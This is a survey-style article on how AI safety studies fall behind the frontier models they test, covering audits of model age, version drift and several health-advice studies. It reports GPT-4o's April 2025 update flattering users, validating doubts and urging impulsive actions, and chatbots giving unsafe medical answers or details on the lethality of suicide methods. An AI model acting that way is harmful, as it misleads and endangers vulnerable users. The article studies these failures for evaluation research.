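# Publication lag in academic safety tests of frontier AI models

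## How a tested model becomes outdated before the study appears

Publication lag is the time between running a test and making its results public. It occurs in every science, but it is a particular problem in research on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), because developers may change, replace or withdraw the commercial products being tested while the researchers are still writing up. As a result, even a sound study may describe a system that its readers no longer use.

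Most of the products at issue are frontier models, a term without a fixed definition. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026), an audit of 40 recent publications, applies it to any recently released, high-capability general-purpose system, even if it is not the best at every task. This includes the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) defines the frontier on a given date more strictly, as the single publicly available model with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

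Developers make safety claims about new models mainly in launch posts and system cards. A launch post announces the model and often compares it with its predecessor. Iacono notes that OpenAI's post for GPT-5 reported about 45% fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on web-search queries resembling real use. A system card is a longer report on the safety tests behind a major release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company's tests covered at that time. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. Staff also checked answers about suicide and health and, for the most capable models, whether a release could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Teams inside and outside the company tried to provoke harmful behaviour, a practice called red teaming.

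In an academic re-test, outside researchers check such a claim. They pick a behaviour that the developer says is under control, write prompts or scenarios meant to bring it out, give them to the model, and score the answers against a key or with expert raters. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, a small example, examined how misleading context affected the diagnoses of five chatbots. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Other researchers have people use a chatbot and measure what they do with its answers, or experiment on a model's inner workings to find what produces a behaviour.

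### From access to citation

A study passes through roughly ten stages before it reaches the people who rely on it: model access, ethics approval, test design, data collection, scoring, writing, peer review, publication, press coverage and citation. Good timings exist for some of these stages but seem to be missing for others, and hardly any of the available figures are for safety tests.

Getting access to a chatbot on general sale takes little longer than opening an account. *A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations* tested OpenAI's o1-preview six days after its release in September 2024. Sometimes a paywall or an interruption restricts access. *Performance of ChatGPT on optometry and vision science exam questions* used GPT-4 through either a paid ChatGPT subscription or Poe, another company's service, which offered limited access to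 it in early 2023. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 but had to restore access to it on 1 July, according to Iacono.

The need for ethics approval depends on whether people take part. The residency-exam study needed none, since it used public questions and no human subjects. When a study does need approval, the wait runs from days to about two months. The University of Michigan's *U-M HRPP Metrics* (2025) gives typical times for the university's behavioural-science board in fiscal year 2025: 55 days for full-committee review, 33 for expedited review and 10.5 for low-risk studies in the exempt category. These figures include the time researchers spend on corrections. The Icahn School of Medicine's *Q3 July to September 2025 Quarterly Report* (2025) gives similar medians, 60 days for full-board review and 36 for expedited review.

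Collecting data usually takes little time when a test consists only of prompts. The residency-exam researchers tested GPT-4 from 6 to 30 September 2023 and GPT-4o over about six weeks the following summer. The radiology team tested all five chatbots within a month. Testing for the optometry study, however, ran from February 2023 to January 2025, and the paper notes that the product was "constantly updated" throughout.

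Nobody seems to have published how long test design, scoring and writing take for safety tests. The range must be wide, because software can mark multiple-choice answers in minutes, while experts who rate long conversations may need weeks. Iacono finished his entire audit in two days, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Pro helping to search, calculate and draft, but he worked from published papers and ran no tests on models. For randomised trials, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, give an overall figure of one to two years from design to publication.

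Researchers have much better data on how long peer review and publication take, though mainly from biomedicine. *The true latency of biomedical research papers* (Manganaro, 2024) linked the first preprint version of 129,769 manuscripts to the resulting journal articles, so its figures include time lost to rejections by other journals. The median time from preprint to journal article was 199 days. Medians ranged from 139 days in infectious diseases, where COVID-19 papers lowered the figure, to 238 days in radiology and imaging. Gringras and Salahshoor, who studied evaluations of language models, arrived at a similar 180 days from submission to publication.

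Review accounts for most of that time. *Biomedical and life science articles by female researchers spend longer under review* (Alvarez-Ponce, Batz and Torres, 2026) measured the time from submission to acceptance across the PubMed database. Its figure for papers with a female corresponding author was 115 days, nearly two weeks more than for men, according to Times Higher Education's *Papers by female scientists spend ‘weeks longer in peer review’* (2026). Publication then adds about a month. At the Royal Society journals *Open Biology* and *Proceedings B*, articles appear online 35 and 32 days after the final decision, according to the Royal Society's *Publishing times*. At HKS Misinformation Review, which aims at speed, a first decision took only 9 days in 2024, but acceptance took 124 days and publication another 32, according to its *About our Numbers* (2025).

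Suppose that a team starts testing a chatbot on the day of its release, collects data for three to six weeks and then needs Manganaro's median of 199 days to get the manuscript into a journal. The article appears roughly seven to eight months after the release, even if design, scoring and writing take no time. Expedited ethics review adds another month. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that a model family gets a successor every six to nine months, so even a team this fast would publish at about the time its model stopped being the newest. In practice, models are even older by publication, partly because many teams choose an old model to begin with. Readers cannot work out the publication lag for most papers, since only 18.4% of the full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor examined state when the tests took place.

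Press coverage can appear as soon as a paper is published, and this is when the lag becomes visible to the public. The *Times Higher Education* article came out on the same day as the paper it describes. *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, an Axios report from February 2026, gives the example of an Oxford study in which people often came away from chatbots with wrong health advice. The participants had used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, but ChatGPT had moved on to GPT-5.2 by the time of the Axios report.

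A study can be cited indefinitely. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a hypothetical but plausible case in which researchers test the small model GPT-4o mini without tools or reasoning and write in the abstract that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A newspaper shortens this to "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and clinical and policy documents repeat the sentence without naming the model. Both statements are class-level claims, meaning conclusions about "AI" or "language models" in general that rest on tests of particular models. Systematic reviews also keep old results in circulation. Leung and colleagues searched for studies from November 2022 to March 2026 for their review of language models in mental health care, so its pooled estimates could include results more than three years old.

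### What happens to the model in the meantime

Before the study appears, the developer may change the model without changing its name, release a successor, stop offering the model, or rebuild the product that uses it. Some of these changes are harder for outsiders to notice than others, and they affect published results in different ways.

Changes to a model are hardest to see when its name stays the same. "ChatGPT" and "GPT-4o" are floating labels, meaning that the developer can change what users get without changing the name. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how quickly this can happen. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled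 anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took around 24 hours. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), the company issued its first statement on 29 April. Its detailed account followed on 2 May.

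Within six days, the label "GPT-4o" had covered the old version, the new version, the new version with different instructions, and the old version again. A researcher who ran a sycophancy test on the Saturday would have measured a version no longer in use by the middle of the next week, and a team collecting data over six weeks would have unknowingly mixed results from all of these. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It also had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and its other evaluations had looked good. Outsiders could not rely on a new system card as a cue to re-test, since OpenAI describes its safety testing in system cards only for big launches. By its own count, it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within a year.

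Researchers can avoid part of this problem by testing a snapshot, a dated and fixed version that they call by its identifier through a programming interface (API). Versions that share a name can perform differently. In *Same Name, Moving Target*, a letter criticising the mental health review by Leung and colleagues, Zhang (2026) points out that GPT-4's accuracy in identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between the March and June 2023 snapshots. That is one narrow task, but a review that lists both versions as "GPT-4" treats them as a single intervention. In *Authors’ Reply*, Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026) accept the point and add that they had recorded versions and test dates as the original studies reported them. Studies often have little version information to report. The radiology team could record only the date of each query and the model name on the screen, because not every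 platform shows its users the exact build.

Supersession is easier to notice because developers advertise new models. A model is superseded when its developer releases a successor in the same family, even if the older model is still available. Results for the older model remain true of that model but may not hold for the new one. A small change in version number does not reliably indicate a small change in performance. Iacono cites OpenAI's reported gains of 5.8 to 15.1 points on four benchmarks from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6, including 11.0 points on a test of professional health questions. He warns that such launch figures may reflect changes in prompts and tools as well as in the model.

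When a developer retires a model, it stops offering it, and outsiders can no longer run the model unless its parameters are public. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5 was released in June 2024 and retired in October 2025, and that the base version of GPT-5 was released in August 2025 with retirement planned for December 2026. Both periods are about sixteen months. A randomised trial takes one to two years, so a model can be retired before a trial of it is finished.

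The last kind of change is to the system around the model, while the model itself stays the same. Iacono calls this system distance and includes in it web search, document retrieval, memory, tools, the amount of reasoning the product allows, and routing, in which a product passes some requests to another model. Routing is especially a problem for safety tests because safeguards look for the same harmful prompts that safety researchers send. Iacono notes that Anthropic reported that requests to Claude Fable 5 that set off its safeguards could go to Opus 4.8 instead, so a re-test of Fable 5 might partly measure Opus 4.8. A product may then look safer or less safe than the model it is named after. The Sunday night change to GPT-4o's system prompt was also of this kind, because the updated model stayed in place for a few more hours while its instructions, and presumably its answers, changed.

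### Model age and claim currency

Iacono argues against using a fixed cutoff, such as distrusting any study of a model more than a year old. He separates model age, the time between the release of the newest model in a study and the study's appearance, from claim currency, the extent to which a conclusion still has support after the models and products around it have changed. For example, a report that GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, scored 68% is a dated observation and does not expire, whereas "Large language models achieve 68%" rests on the same experiment but describes a population of models that keeps changing. On this view, a 500-day-old study may remain the best source on the system it tested, while a 20-day-old benchmark may already mislead if its result is worded as a fact about AI in general.

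The GPT-4o episode shows that a finding can go out of date while the model's measured age barely changes. For a floating label, which can refer to different versions over time, Iacono counts age from the public release of the model family. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, so the model under test on 26 April 2025 was almost a year old by that rule, although the version users had was two days old. A claim that "GPT-4o is sycophantic to this degree" was out of date two or three days later.

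Some conclusions become outdated faster than others, so Iacono sorts them into four types and gives each a minimum reporting step. The table shows his types and expected sensitivities, with examples from safety testing added as illustrations.

| Type of claim | Example from safety testing | Expected sensitivity to change |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | A model can, or cannot, complete a simulated cyberattack | High after a major successor or a material change in the test set-up |
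| Deployed-system behaviour | A chatbot refuses nine in ten requests for help with a weapon | High when the product, access route, policy or test set-up changes |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | Models give way more often when the user sounds certain | Variable: the pattern may persist when the score changes |
| Human and institutional effects | People who consult a chatbot make worse decisions about their health | Often slower, but still dependent on the model |

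Refusal rates, a common result of safety re-tests, fall under deployed-system behaviour, where a claim can become outdated even without a new model. The Oxford health study's findings are among those that become outdated more slowly. Axios reports that the wrong advice came mostly from how users asked their questions, and people's habits of asking do not change with a product release. But a newer chatbot might ask the follow-up question that the older ones left out, so the findings still depend partly on the model, as the table's last row allows.

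Iacono proposes the scheme as a reporting aid, "not a validated expiry schedule". He derived it from 40 publications that he selected and coded alone, and despite his paper's title, he estimates no rate of decay. Nobody has yet shown that two reviewers would put the same conclusion in the same row, or that claims in the upper rows fail sooner than those in the lower ones. A single study can also contain claims that belong in different rows. For example, a rate of flattery measured on GPT-4o in late April 2025 was out of date within days, but OpenAI's tentative explanation, that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can favour agreeable answers, describes a mechanism that could apply to any later model trained the same way.

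## Audits of the literature: how old the tested models are

Three audits from 2026 measured how far studies of language models lag behind the models on the market. Iacono measured the lag in days, Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured it in quarters, and Gringras and Salahshoor compared models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three found a considerable lag, and the two larger audits found that it is growing. It is harder to tell how much of the lag comes from slow publication, and none of the audits gives a separate figure for safety re-tests.

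| Audit | Studies covered | What the authors measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iacono | 40 hand-picked studies, July 2025 to July 2026 | Days from the release of the newest tested model to the study's appearance | Median of 281 days |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 11,628 medical records, January 2023 to June 2026 | Quarters from the latest release in the newest model family named to publication | Mean up from 1.33 to 6.08 quarters |
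| Gringras and Salahshoor | 18,574 papers from several fields, January 2022 to April 2026 | Index points between the tested model and the best one available at the time of the test | Median of 10.45 points, widening by 4.07 a year |

### Model age at publication

Iacono's measure, model age, is the simplest of the three. One journal article in his records compared chatbots on Persian surgical board examinations. The newest model it tested was GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. The article came out on 8 May 2026, so its model age was 274 days.

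That is close to the median of 281 days. The middle half of the 40 records fell between 75 and 478 days, and the full range was 11 to 939. In 35 records, at least one tested model already had a successor when the study appeared.

These figures describe only the 40 records, which Iacono chose to cover a wide range of tasks, without a fixed search string. All 40 include an OpenAI model, whereas OpenAI systems made up 65.7% of the models in a review of 4,609 clinical studies by Chen and colleagues, which he cites. His rule also makes some studies look more current than they are, because a single late addition sets the age of the whole study. In one article on predicting human social decisions, the main experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, but his rule counts only GPT-4o, which was added as a check in July 2025.

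Bin Tareaf and colleagues covered far more studies, but in less detail. They searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical literature, and had software look for the names of 53 model families in titles and abstracts. Reviews and commentaries stayed in the collection. About half of the records, 5,775, named a family that the team could date. For each of these, the lag is

lag = quarter of publication − quarter of the latest release in the newest family named,

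where only releases available by the time of publication count. Take a randomised trial from the second quarter of 2026 that names GPT-4 in its abstract. The last GPT-4 release in the team's table is GPT-4.1, from the second quarter of 2025, so the trial gets a lag of four quarters. If the researchers had in fact used the original GPT-4, from the first quarter of 2023, the model would have been 13 quarters old. Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose the generous rule on purpose, to avoid exaggerating the lag.

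Even so, the mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters at the start of 2023 to 6.08 in the second quarter of 2026, or from about four months to eighteen. The fitted trend is an increase of 0.329 quarters per quarter. When the team assumed that each study had tested the earliest release of every model family it named, the trend doubled to 0.673. The versions researchers actually tested must fall between those implied by the two assumptions.

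Another problem has the opposite effect, making the lag for the last two quarters somewhat too high by the team's own definition. The release table, which the team compiled by hand, stops at the end of 2025. Gringras and Salahshoor note that GPT-5.5 reached OpenAI's API on 24 April 2026 and that DeepSeek released V4 Pro the same day. Under the generous rule, a study from that quarter that names DeepSeek should get a lag of zero, but it gets five quarters because the last DeepSeek model in the table is R1, from early 2025. The table also treats Kimi as a family without releases since 2023, although Iacono lists a new Kimi model from July 2026. Nobody has recalculated the lag with a complete table.

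### How much of the growth researchers avoided

The lag can grow even if researchers do nothing differently. When a developer stops updating a model family, studies that name this family become one quarter more outdated with every quarter that passes. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore compared the observed trend with a counterfactual, in which each family keeps the share of studies that it had in 2023. Under that assumption, the mean lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters by the second quarter of 2026. The share of this growth that researchers avoided by moving to newer families is

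1 − 0.329 / 0.753 = 1 − 0.437 = 0.563, or about 56%.

The team estimates 56.2% (95% confidence interval 49.9% to 65.2%). A value of 100% would mean that the lag had stayed constant, and 0% would mean that researchers had kept naming the same families in the same proportions. The figure is 64.7% if the starting point is only the first quarter of 2023.

The counterfactual assumes that developers would have released the same models on the same dates whatever researchers did. It also gives no weight to families that first appeared after 2023, such as OpenAI's o-series, since nobody could have named them then. Its definition of a move is more questionable. Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 counts as a change of family, but replacing the original GPT-4 with GPT-4o does not, and the rule credits everyone who names GPT-4 with the newer version. The 56% therefore describes how researchers switched between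 families, not whether they kept up with new versions within a family, which is often what matters in a safety re-test.

### The capability gap at the time of the test

Age in days or quarters treats all releases alike, although some successors are barely better than the model they replace and others are much better. It also cannot distinguish a developer's strongest model from a cheaper one released on the same day. Gringras and Salahshoor measured capability instead. They searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work, and had a DeepSeek model read the titles and abstracts of 112,303 candidates. It admitted 18,574 papers that evaluate a named language model, from medicine, law, coding, education, scientific reasoning and a large residual group. Their measure is

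capability gap = score of the best model available on the test date − score of the best model the paper tested.

The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses results from many benchmarks to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between models' scores are meaningful.

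Most papers do not state when the tests took place. For these, Gringras and Salahshoor assume a date 180 days before publication, or the model's release date if that is later. For example, if a paper published on 1 March 2024 tests GPT-3.5 Turbo and gives no test date, the assumed date is 3 September 2023. GPT-4 was the best model available then, and the gap between the two models is 12.63 points. Exactly 1,333 papers, about a tenth of those with a score, have this same gap.

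The authors could calculate the gap for 12,668 papers. The median was 10.45 points, and the middle half of papers fell between 1.12 and 16.72. For comparison, they averaged four steps between major versions in the same product line, such as Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and got 12.29 points. The typical paper thus tested a model almost one generation behind the best. About one paper in six tested the best model.

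The gap widened by 4.07 points per year of publication. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the scores of the models in the papers must have risen by about eight points a year. Researchers have been moving to better models, only about a third more slowly than developers have released them. This is consistent with the PubMed audit, although the two audits use different measures and mostly different papers.

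The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. For the 746 papers that state a usable test date and tested a model with a score, the median was only 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. Researchers who report dates may be more careful and choose newer models. But the assumed delay of 180 days between testing and publication may also be too short. If a team ran its tests a year before publication, the formula compares its model with competitors that did not exist yet, and so counts part of the publication lag as a capability gap. When Gringras and Salahshoor assumed no delay, the median was 14.84 points, and with 365 days it was 3.83, close to the figure for papers with known dates. This is consistent with many papers taking nearer a year than six months, but does not prove it, since the papers that state dates come disproportionately from medicine.

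Vague model names add to the uncertainty. When a paper says only "ChatGPT", the main analysis treats it as GPT-3.5 Turbo. By this rule, 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025 tested nothing better than GPT-3.5, but only 174 of them name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Matching the label instead to the model ChatGPT probably ran at the time lowered the overall median modestly, to 9.01 points. The choice of rule has a larger effect on the extreme cases, with gaps of about 30 points.

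The three measures can give quite different results for the same article. The study of Persian surgical examinations has a model age of 274 days. Its capability gap is probably close to zero, because the researchers ran all tests in September 2025, when GPT-5 was weeks old and at or near the top of the index. The PubMed rule would give it two quarters, because its title names Gemini and the latest Gemini release in the table is Gemini 3, from the end of 2025. The Gemini model the researchers tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

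### Slow research or old models by choice

A tested model can be old at publication because the researchers chose an old model or because a long time passed after the test. Faster publication would reduce only the delay after the test, so it matters which cause is larger. Iacono does not separate the two, but for some records his appendix gives test dates that are precise enough to separate them. For six journal articles, the table splits the model's age at publication into its age when tested and the delay afterward, using the middle of the month where he gives only a month.

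| Subject of the article | Newest model | Age when tested (days) | Wait until publication (days) | Model age (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical board examinations | GPT-5 | about 40 | about 235 | 274 |
| Divergent and convergent thinking | DeepSeek-V3 | about 50 | about 250 | 300 |
| Diabetes guidance | GPT-4o, August 2024 snapshot | about 40 | about 440 | 479 |
| The nature of science | GPT-4o | 165 | 474 | 639 |
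| Tools for detecting AI text | GPT-4o | about 370 | about 410 | 777 |
| Predicting social decisions | GPT-4o | about 430 | about 45 | 477 |

In the first four articles, most of the model's age at publication built up after the test, because the researchers used a fairly new model and then waited eight months or more for the article to appear. In the last one, the researchers added an already old model shortly before publication. Six articles are too few to show which pattern is more common, but they show that a long wait for publication can account for nearly all of a model's age.

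Bin Tareaf and colleagues come to the opposite conclusion for medicine. In their collection, randomised trials evaluated models 4.62 quarters older than those in the reference group of other empirical studies, by a regression on medians. (A regression on means gave 1.57 quarters, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.) Among studies that name a model family still under development, the difference shrank to 0.02 quarters, with an interval from −0.50 to 0.55. Of the trials, 62.1% named only discontinued families, against 24.9% of studies comparing several models. The team concludes that the lag comes from the models that trial researchers choose, not from the time that trials take.

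That would be an important finding, because researchers can change their choice of model more easily than the length of a trial. But it rests on only 22 randomised trials, and the authors say that so few could reveal only a large remaining difference. A more serious problem is that their method produces much of the result.

If each study is credited with its family's latest release, all studies from the same quarter whose newest family is GPT-4 get the same lag, no matter which version the researchers used or when they used it. A trial that tested the original GPT-4 in 2023 and appeared in the second quarter of 2026 gets a lag of four quarters, as does a quick comparison from the same quarter that tested GPT-4.1 a month earlier. The data therefore omit the three years that the trial took. Under this rule, lags cannot differ between slow and fast designs within a family, and they can differ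 only slightly between the major families still under development. In that quarter, the lag is two quarters for Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, four for GPT-4, Llama and Qwen, and five for DeepSeek. Of the 22 trials, 11 name GPT-4 and four name DeepSeek.

Restricting the comparison to active families removes most of the differences that remain. Bin Tareaf and colleagues call a family active if its latest release came in 2024 or later, and discontinued otherwise, even if its developer still offers it. By the last quarter of 2024, every active family already available had a release from that year, and no discontinued family did. From then on, the restriction keeps the studies with shorter lags and drops those with longer ones. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, every study it keeps has a lag of at most nine quarters, and every study it drops has a lag of at least ten. Their release table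 therefore shows that the split selects on the outcome in the later part of their period, although they argue that it does not, because the split is a property of the family and not of the study.

A trial can also end up in the discontinued group because it was slow. Suppose a team chose ChatGPT in January 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5 and was OpenAI's newest chatbot, and published in 2026. The analysis would attribute the lag to model selection, although it came from the three years the team spent on the trial.

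Finally, the software assigns any mention of "ChatGPT" to the GPT-3.5 family, which counts as discontinued. A trial from the second quarter of 2026 that tested ChatGPT running on GPT-5 but did not name the version in its abstract would get a lag of 13 quarters. As printed, the search pattern seems to treat even "ChatGPT-4o" this way, because the pattern for GPT-4 requires a name that begins with "GPT". This affects a large part of the collection, since 2,070 records mention GPT-3.5 or ChatGPT. It probably affects trials more than other empirical studies, because trial abstracts specify the version least often. Some of the 62.1% may have tested newer models than the software assigned to them.

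Without this argument, the remaining finding is that trials more often name an old model family or an unspecified ChatGPT. We cannot tell from this whether the researchers chose badly, worked slowly or described the model poorly. A better test would record when the researchers in each study chose a model, ran it and published, and would use the version they tested.

The other large audit provides stronger evidence for the role of choice. In the 746 papers that state a test date, delay after the test cannot affect the capability gap, yet half of them report tests of a model at least 3.52 points behind the best one available at the time. Gringras and Salahshoor also found 4,014 papers in which researchers tested a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family, released within 90 days of it, was already available. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points. This figure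 is fragile because 2,588 of the pairs consist of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, whose recorded release dates are exactly 90 days apart. Moving GPT-4's date by one day, to the date OpenAI gives, lowers the median to 8.54. Even that is well above zero, and slow peer review cannot explain why researchers tested the weaker model when both were available.

The reasons for such choices remain unclear. Cost and limited access are plausible, and a hospital or school may be able to use only one product. Gringras and Salahshoor did not measure any of these factors. They also say they cannot separate the effect of peer review from other causes, because they compare different papers from different years and do not follow the same paper from test to publication. Subtracting a typical review time from the gap would not work either, because review time is measured in days and the gap in index points. The evidence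 supports both peer review and the choice of model as causes of the gap, but nobody has yet estimated how much each contributes.

### Negative findings and claims about "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor analyzed 12,660 papers and did not find larger capability gaps in those with negative conclusions about AI than in those with positive ones. One might expect larger gaps if testing weak models makes AI look worse in the literature than it is. After adjusting for field, year and journal, they found that the gaps were 0.29 points smaller in papers with negative conclusions, with an interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger.

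This null result is fairly informative because the interval rules out a difference of even one point, while a model generation corresponds to about twelve points. Its main weakness is that the software agreed with the human coders on whether a conclusion was positive or negative slightly less often than the authors had required in advance. Coding errors related to model age could hide a real difference.

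Negative findings may still be less durable than positive ones despite this result. If an old model can pass an examination, its successors usually can too, but an old model's failure may disappear with the next release. Equal gaps at the time of the test therefore don't show how many negative findings would hold if the tests were repeated on newer models. Safety results can change in either direction, because a developer can fix a fault that researchers reported and can also introduce one that the older model did not have.

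Gringras and Salahshoor also counted class-level claims. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts make one, with a confidence interval from 47.3% to 57.9%. The software itself found such claims in only about 42%. Comparison with abstracts that two people had coded showed that it recognised roughly three quarters of the class-level claims and wrongly flagged about one in twenty of the other abstracts. A simple correction for these error rates gives

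(0.42 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) = 0.53,

which is close to the published estimate from a more elaborate method. The two coders did not always agree, and using only one or the other as the standard gives 50.2% or 58.6%. "About half" is therefore a fair description.

Class-level claims, which are about language models in general, are also becoming more common. The odds that an abstract makes one rose by 23% with each year of publication. Among the abstracts coded by people, the share rose from 42.4% in 2022–2024 to 59.9% in 2025–2026. Meanwhile, the tested models fell further behind the best ones.

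Some class-level claims are justified, but the audit does not judge which. A conclusion about "language models" counts the same whether it rests on tests of a dozen leading systems or one cheap one. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore also counted papers that had a gap of at least 12 points, lacked information about the model's settings, and made a class-level claim without any human or professional comparison. In the four fields where they expected such a comparison, 8.9% of papers (790 of 8,921) had all of these faults. The share was 36.8% under a looser definition that required either the class-level wording or the missing comparison, rather than both.

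### What the audits can and cannot tell us about safety re-tests

Almost all the papers in these audits concern what models can do, and many are about medicine. Bin Tareaf and colleagues searched only medical literature. Medicine is also the largest of the named fields in the OpenAlex collection, with 6,108 papers. Iacono's 40 records cover examinations, teaching, programming and clinical questions. Judging by their titles, none re-tests a developer's safety claim.

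The median gap may not apply to safety research, because the gap varies so much between fields. It was 3.09 points in scientific reasoning and 12.63 in education. There is no good basis for judging whether safety researchers are closer to the frontier than most or further behind. They might be closer because many of them study new models for their own sake and release their work early, but they might be further behind if their tests need months of expert rating.

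Even an accurate measure of the capability gap between the models in safety studies and the frontier would not show that the studies' findings had changed. The capabilities index combines tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and multi-step tasks, none of which measures whether a model flatters its users or refuses to help with a weapon. An audit based on a single score for "GPT-4o" would give the same gap for the sycophantic update of April 2025 and for the version that OpenAI restored days later. Conversely, a successor may score ten points higher and behave no differently under pressure from a user. Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", and they did not repeat any of the experiments in their collection.

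The best available model may also be the wrong comparison. If most people use a free or cheap chatbot, a safety test of that chatbot is useful even when a stronger model exists, but testing the weaker model would count as a shortcoming under the capability gap measure. Gringras and Salahshoor planned a second analysis that compared the models tested in papers only with affordable ones, but did not run it because it required the price of every model on every test date.

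Nobody seems to have published an audit of model age that covers only safety re-tests, and the most similar studies examine other problems. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues compared safety claims with benchmark evidence. Gringras and Salahshoor describe that paper as the closest precedent for their method. According to Iacono, Evertz and colleagues found at least one methodological pitfall in each of 72 papers on security and software engineering in *Chasing Shadows* (2026).

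Some of the data for such an audit already exist. Bin Tareaf and colleagues included a search block on governance, regulation and safety evaluation, with terms such as "red teaming" and "algorithmic audit". They do not report the lag for this group, but they have published their search strings and a list of all records with publication quarters and model families. Someone could use these to calculate a first figure for the lag in medical safety research, after completing the release table and checking the full texts to see which versions the researchers tested and when.

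## Prompt tests run once on a deployed chatbot

In the most common academic re-test of a chatbot's safety, researchers give a fixed set of prompts to one or a few chatbots during a single period of data collection. They usually report a failure rate, such as the share of answers that doctors considered unsafe. Some use another language model to score the answers, which allows much larger tests. *Beyond Simulations* tested its authors' own mental-health chatbot alongside OpenAI's models, and in one part of the study a language model judged 20,000 answers. In two of the studies described below, clinicians rated every answer, 888 in one and 474 in the other.

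### Four studies of health advice

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots the kind of question people type into a search engine, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. They entered 222 questions once each into the public websites of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta's Llama, without further instructions. Fifteen physicians, who did not know which chatbot wrote each answer, marked the answers as acceptable or problematic and flagged those that could harm a patient.

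The physicians found problems in 21.6% of the answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 27.5% from Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% from GPT-4o and 43.2% from Llama. They considered 5.0% of Claude's answers and 13.5% of GPT-4o's unsafe. Several chatbots, for example, recommended giving water to infants, which can kill them. Only one physician rated each answer. With 222 questions, a rate like GPT-4o's also has a margin of sampling error of about six percentage points in either direction. After correction for multiple comparisons, the share of problematic answers differed significantly only between Llama and Claude and between Llama and Gemini.

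The chatbots also tended to fail on different questions. Only nine of the 222 questions drew a problematic answer from all four, and the correlations between their results were weak to moderate, from 0.26 to 0.38. A failure by one company's model was a poor predictor of whether another's would fail the same question, even when both were on the market at the same time. This is a reason to distrust claims about chatbots in general that are based on a single model, whatever its age.

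A team at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times, which produced 9,000 responses, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Well Responding to Low and High Risk Suicide Questions* (2025). Clinicians had first sorted the questions into five levels of risk. The researchers recorded whether a chatbot answered directly, but did not rate the quality of the answer. The study appeared in the journal *Psychiatric Services*.

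All three chatbots regularly refused the highest-risk questions, according to the Associated Press' *Study Says AI Chatbots Need to Fix Suicide Response* (2025). But ChatGPT consistently answered some slightly less direct questions about how lethal different methods are, and Claude answered some of them too. Gemini often refused to give even basic statistics, so its low rate of direct answers did not necessarily make it more helpful to a person in distress.

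Asking each question 100 times shows how consistently a chatbot handles one wording, but the study covers only 30 questions and only single messages. OpenAI told the Associated Press that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. The study therefore tested ChatGPT under the conditions in which OpenAI expected its safeguards to work best, and its results provide little evidence about long conversations.

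In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2025), Amandeep Jutla of Columbia University and colleagues added a control group. They wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might type, and matched each with a statement of similar length and structure but without psychotic content. They entered all 158 into three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5 Auto (then the default for paying users), GPT-4o (the previous default) and the free version available without an account. Two clinicians who did not know which version had produced each answer rated it as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate. When the clinicians disagreed, the team took the midpoint and rounded it in ChatGPT's favour.

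Even with this lenient scoring, all three versions of ChatGPT responded inappropriately much more often to the psychotic statements than to the matched ones. The matched statements were similar but had no psychotic content, which shows that this content caused the difference. The free version did worst and GPT-5 did better, according to JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, although the confidence intervals for the three versions overlapped. "Free" can refer to different models over time, so the published description doesn't establish which model produced the worst results.

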